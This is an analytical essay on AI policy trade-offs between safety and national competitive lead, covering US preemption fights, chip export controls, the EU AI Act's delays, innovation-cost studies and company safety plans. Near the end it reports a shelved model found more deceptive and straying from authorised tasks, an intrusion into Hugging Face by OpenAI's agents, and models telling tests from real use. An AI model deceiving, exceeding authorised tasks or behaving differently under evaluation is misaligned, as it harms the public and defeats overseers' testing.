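The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that managing AI's risks helps to sustain American leadership. Besides public trust, a plausible reason is that it could help to avoid a political backlash. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* warns that disruption from AI could provoke such a backlash and lead to badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. A country that skipped an easy precaution and then had a serious accident might lose more of its lead to the backlash than it would have lost by taking the precaution.

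Whether that is true of a given rule depends on how much delay the rule causes and how much it prevents. Suppose a safety test takes one month off the lead, and skipping it creates a 20% chance of an accident that makes the government halt development for ten months. Skipping the test would then shorten the lead by two months on average, so even someone who cares only about leading has reason to run it. If the chance of an accident is 5%, the average loss from skipping the test is half a month, so running it shortens the lead overall. The test may still be worth having, but only because it protects people.

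The CNAS argument therefore supports adding safety measures only until the next one would reduce the lead more than it protects it. People who put safety first would often go further. A test that guards against a small chance of a pandemic could be well worth losing three months of lead, even if it never preserved that much lead in return. The argument is weakest when accidents would mainly hurt foreigners or future generations, because such accidents are less likely to cause a backlash at home.

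Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race to justify looser standards than engineers have long applied to nuclear plants and military equipment. They think this puts national security itself at risk, and they would hold military AI to established safety standards. The Pentagon's statement that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment is an example of the reasoning they oppose. Khlaaf and West also criticise speculation about existential risk, which sets them apart from Soares and Kokotajlo.

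Their argument is strongest where an unreliable system is useless to its owner. A drone that attacks its own army's soldiers gives that army no edge, however early it arrives, so the time spent fixing it isn't really a sacrifice. In such cases, safety and a lead seem to conflict because people measure the lead by release dates instead of by which systems work. Governments could avoid much of this confusion by counting only systems that have passed a reliability test when they compare themselves with rivals.

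But a system can be reliable for its owner and dangerous to everyone else. An AI that finds weaknesses in enemy computer networks might work perfectly for the army that built it and be catastrophic if stolen. Protecting it might take months of security work that does nothing for its performance. A rival that skipped this work would have its own version sooner, whether or not anyone called the contest a race. Khlaaf and West's criticism shows that officials should not accept "China" as a sufficient reason for a lower standard, but the security work would still take time.

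The conflict shrinks further if both countries have to do the same work, though each would still delay some benefits and want proof that the other was not cheating. A country acting alone still faces a trade-off wherever a precaution takes more time than it saves, which is true of some precautions against the worst dangers.

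## What has happened where each priority was put first

Governments have tried all three priorities. The US federal government has put a competitive edge first since January 2025, the European Union has passed binding safety rules, and California and New York have chosen disclosure. Most of these policies apply to the same few companies at the same time, so it is hard to tell what difference each one has made.

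### Clearing the path for American companies

In July 2025, the Trump administration argued that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if the United States is to keep its lead in AI. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as copied in AGORA, told agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under President Biden, and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI funding. But the plan also called for research on controlling AI systems, because the armed forces can't rely on software whose behaviour they can't predict. It blamed slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and a lack of clear risk standards, which is close to what supporters of regulation argue about trust.

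The administration saw state laws as the main obstacle at home. The law firm White & Case describes an earlier attempt in Congress to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from the budget bill, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* (2026).

Trump then acted by executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed on 11 December, set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order can only start lawsuits, agency proceedings and funding disputes that might cancel a state law, since it can't cancel one by itself, as the law firm Baker Botts points out.

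The order also treats some disclosure requirements as a burden. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might force developers to reveal information in violation of the constitutional right to free speech. The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards. An administration that puts a competitive edge first may therefore accept transparency requirements only if they are light and uniform.

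The clearest result came in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to manage the risk of discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly requires companies to tell people when they use such systems and to explain unfavorable decisions. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that many safety and testing requirements had been dropped. Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but companies had attacked the law from the start and Colorado had already delayed it once.

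ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that other states were passing more AI laws, not fewer, six months after the order. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's original one, but critics say the agency lacks the power to do this.

Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, and it has not. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, also sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, with heavier duties for larger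 developers. It would also stop states from adding their own duties for developers in much the same areas. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

In November Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set a minimum instead, so that states could keep stricter rules. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves that version's chances. For now, no federal statute overrides the state laws.

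One of the administration's arguments for overriding state AI laws is that start-ups can't cope with 50 sets of rules. That is a reasonable complaint about laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses, but a weak one about the main duties in California's SB 53, which exempt smaller developers.

### Chip controls and the size of the lead

Unlike the rest of this policy, export controls restrict companies. The United States began limiting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed direction several times since. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it relaxed the rules so that officials would consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. In May, the BIS (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies still need a licence when they receive the chips outside China.

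The November rule closes a gap by covering rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold for "significant" computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, while the largest American data centres use hundreds of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with exceptions for American companies, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on.

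The same rule formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. So the policy became stricter about chips and looser about trained models. It may change again, since Congress was considering tighter chip controls in early December, according to The Washington Sun.

The United States is ahead of China on both AI capability and spending. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53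 billion over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

A ninefold difference in spending has therefore produced a lead of several months. Chan says the lead is not larger partly because Chinese models are more efficient. He also points out that China leads the United States on one measure of adoption, downloads by developers from Hugging Face, where many Chinese companies publish their models for free.

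It is harder to say how much of the lead the controls created. Chan thinks they have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to get, which is plausible. But he also says Chinese companies have much less capital, and a company that can't afford 100,000 chips would be behind even if it were allowed to buy them. Chinese companies have also smuggled chips, rented them abroad and trained their models on the output of American ones. The seven-month gap occurred under leaky controls, and tight controls might have produced a larger one.

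Chan also warns that the controls may have sped up China's own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, while Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. But Chinese companies would gain market share if American chips disappeared, even if they made no more chips than before. If Nvidia had sold 90 chips for every ten Chinese ones, the Chinese share would reach 41% when Nvidia's sales fell to 14. Production figures would be better evidence, and Chan gives some large ones, such as the 750,000 of its newest AI chips that Huawei expected to make in 2026. But these are plans, and China had set out to lead the world in chips as early as 2014, before the controls.

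The November rule may be easier to evaluate because it has a clear starting date and affects some Chinese companies more than others. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. If companies that relied on rented chips slow down and those with their own do not, that would be good evidence that the rule works. But American companies are also making their models harder to copy, so even this comparison would be imperfect.

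### Europe's safety rules and their delay

The EU's AI Act is the main Western example of binding safety regulation. Its two most relevant parts have had different histories. One covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Developers must manage risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and check that the system meets the rules before selling it.

The other part covers general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that this group includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it doesn't license models before release.

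In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of those duties would have applied. The table shows the current status of the main parts of the act.

| Part of the AI Act | Date before the change | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
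| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, education, migration and access to essential services among the other fields given more time. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the extra time to a wish to have technical standards and guidelines ready before companies must comply. Competitiveness was also a reason, since the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to simplify European law. The two reasons are hard to separate because complying with a rule costs more when its standards are unfinished.

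The EU delayed rules for a great many ordinary businesses, but it did not give up on safety regulation in order to compete. It kept the rules for a few large developers, which matter most for frontier AI. The date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models did not change, as the website Tech Jacks Solutions noted after the political agreement in May. The EU also introduced new bans, which the Spanish law firm Garrigues describes, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the omnibus gives the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

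This also means there is very little evidence on whether the frontier rules work. The Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Testing has also become less reliable, which limits how much a law that requires it can improve safety. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous capability.

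### What rules cost innovation

Economists have much more precise measurements of how older rules affect innovation. In France, companies take on many extra labour duties when they reach 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of companies producing patents drops sharply just below that number. Companies just under the threshold also increased their innovation less than others when demand for their products rose, presumably because growing would have brought them under the rules.

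They then used an economic model to estimate the effect on the whole country. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation by a little over 5%. Nearly all of the loss was in small improvements, because companies that did innovate had reason to aim for something big enough to justify the cost of growing past 50 employees.

Researchers have also studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018 and is closer to AI.

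| Study | What the researchers compared | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* | Apps in Google's store before and after the law | About a third of apps left, and the number of new ones fell by half |
| Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* | EU companies and similar American ones | 26% less data stored and 15% less computing |
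| Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* | Companies more and less exposed to the law | Profits 8% lower and sales 2% lower, with large technology companies relatively unaffected |
| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), *Privacy and Market Concentration* | Websites' use of outside technology suppliers just before and after the law | 15% fewer suppliers per site, and a market about 17% more concentrated |

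In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. Output in Italy on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, partly because the ban was easy to avoid. More people in Italy began using tools to get around it.

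These studies apply only partly to frontier AI. The French companies could avoid the rules by staying small, and there were thousands of them. A frontier developer that earns billions won't shrink below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to escape the law. A smaller company might delay growth as it neared the threshold, but few are close to it. The French estimate also mostly reflects small improvements that companies didn't make, while the race between countries is often about large ones.

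The privacy studies show a similar pattern by company size. Chen and colleagues found that small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average. This suggests that paperwork would do relatively little harm to the leading AI companies, and it somewhat supports the suspicion that rules can protect them from smaller competitors.

The 15% fall in computing is more worrying for an AI developer, because the GDPR made data, an important input, more expensive. A safety rule that capped the computing power a company could use for training would also restrict an input. Its cost would depend almost entirely on how low the cap was, which can't be learned from studies of privacy law.

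A company that progressed 5% more slowly than before would lose about 18 days a year. If China advanced at the American companies' old pace, a seven-month American lead would last almost 12 years. A three-month wait before each release would be a much longer delay, at least for customers who need the newest model. The French figure is therefore a fair guess for rules that add paperwork, though probably too high for the largest companies. It is a poor guide to rules that delay or limit the technology itself.

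The estimates also cover only costs. None of these studies estimated the value of privacy or better working conditions, and a study of the benefits of AI rules would have to estimate the value of preventing accidents.

### How states ended up with disclosure

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and takes effect in January 2027.

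Both states had first considered stricter bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. Colorado also ended up with a law based mostly on notice.

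In all three states, legislators wanted safety regulation and settled for transparency when companies or the governor objected. This fits the idea that transparency ranks high in surveys because few people oppose it. It also means the laws aren't proof that legislators preferred transparency.

### What companies disclosed and what they kept back

Companies now publish much more about their safety plans than they did a few years ago. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025, mostly without being legally required to. SB 53 adds penalties for large developers that ignore their own plans.

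In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's published plan required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the plan's wording had been ambiguous. The group could check OpenAI's conduct against its plan only because the company had published both the plan and the rating, but the dispute also gives companies a reason to write vaguer plans.

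Disclosure about how companies build their models has gone less well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers on 100 questions about their data, computing power, models and users.

| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

The fall in scores in 2025 partly reflects harder questions and the addition of companies that share little, so it doesn't prove that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened once people started using their models.

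Fear of rivals can explain only part of this pattern. Rivals would most like to copy training methods, whereas a safety plan has little commercial value. IBM may also have less to lose by answering, because it isn't competing to build the most capable model. But companies also withheld information about how people are harmed by products in use, which would help rivals much less than training methods would.

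The EU tries to deal with this by giving officials more information than the public. Developers can voluntarily sign its July 2025 code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office their full safety plans and a report on each of their most advanced models, but need to publish only summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act, so its refusal mainly affects how it proves compliance. The reports are confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge whether officials use them well.

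### Whether disclosure has helped rivals

There is no public evidence that a rival has gained from a safety plan, test result or incident report published under these laws. But the laws are new and let companies remove trade secrets, so the lack of evidence may only mean that companies withheld the useful parts.

Publishing methods helps rivals. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. By 2023 OpenAI was refusing to reveal GPT-4's size, data or training method, partly because of competition. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to disclose that kind of information.

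Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which doesn't depend on disclosure laws. Chan describes how they collected the models' answers through networks of accounts. They could do this because American companies sell access to their models, and keeping every safety document secret wouldn't prevent it. Chan adds that copying explains only part of their progress, since Chinese researchers also publish innovations of their own. American developers can read those papers too, so openness helps both sides.

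### What companies do when a rival moves ahead

Most safety commitments come from the companies themselves, and several of their plans include a clause about less careful rivals. OpenAI's April 2025 plan allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce that it is relaxing its safeguards, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind describes its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if other developers took similar steps.

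Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. TIME reported that the company would now consider a delay if it both led the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

These clauses reflect the usual worry about slowing down alone, but they tie every company's standard to that of the least careful one. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second can cite it as a reason to relax its own safeguards, and a third can then cite both. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, because a developer that uses an escape clause in its published plan is still following the plan.

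Companies have sometimes been more careful than their plans required, but not always as careful as the public might have hoped. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

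OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Epoch AI found that it roughly matched Anthropic's best public model, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its place at the frontier by shelving the earlier model. This is a counterexample to the claim that no company can stop without falling behind, but it is only one case, and the delay between the planned release and the next model was short. A model that deceives its users and ignores instructions would also have been bad for business, so OpenAI gave up less than it would have by shelving a model that was dangerous but obedient.

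The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July gave the company another reason for caution. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and METR published an independent investigation in August. By November OpenAI was saying that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. It may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its safety plan worked, because the break-in had changed its standards, or because it feared lawsuits and new laws. All three probably played some part.

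California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on this claim. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide how much care a frontier developer owes the public, which SB 53 largely leaves to the developers. States that failed to pass a safety standard could then get one from a judge, but only after harm has occurred and only for that kind of harm.

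Supporters of each priority can cite the break-in, because it happened under all three policies and so can't show which one failed. California's disclosure law was in force and didn't prevent it. Federal policy favoured speed. The EU's duties already applied to OpenAI, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a few weeks later.

### Why no clean comparison exists

The French study was convincing because it compared companies with 49 employees to almost identical companies with 50. No similar comparison is possible for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and they sell the same models in Europe, California and Texas. A company that improves its testing for the European Commission improves it for everyone. If the EU's rules make American models safer, the United States will benefit too, and comparing it with the EU will show no effect.

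Governments also choose policies in response to conditions that themselves affect the results. The United States relaxed its rules when it already had the leading companies, cheap capital and most of the best chips. Europe had few frontier developers before it passed the AI Act, so we can't blame the act for the shortage today. Similarly, OpenAI became stricter after a serious incident, so someone who compared its standards with its record might conclude that strict companies have more accidents.

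The outcomes that matter most are rare. If serious incidents happened about once a year and a new rule halved the rate, the chance of seeing none over two years would be 37% with the rule and 14% without it. Two years without an incident would be mild evidence that the rule worked, and a single incident would be almost no evidence either way. If a catastrophe might happen once in a century, a government could not learn from a few years of waiting whether a rule prevents it.

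Researchers can measure some of the smaller effects. They could record how long developers wait to release a model in Europe after releasing it in the United States, and check whether the wait has grown since August 2026. They could also compare incident reports from companies just above and just below California's revenue threshold, if enough companies ever fall near it. The European delay would measure part of the burden of safety regulation, but not how much the regulation improves safety, because Europeans would still be exposed to whatever the model did elsewhere.
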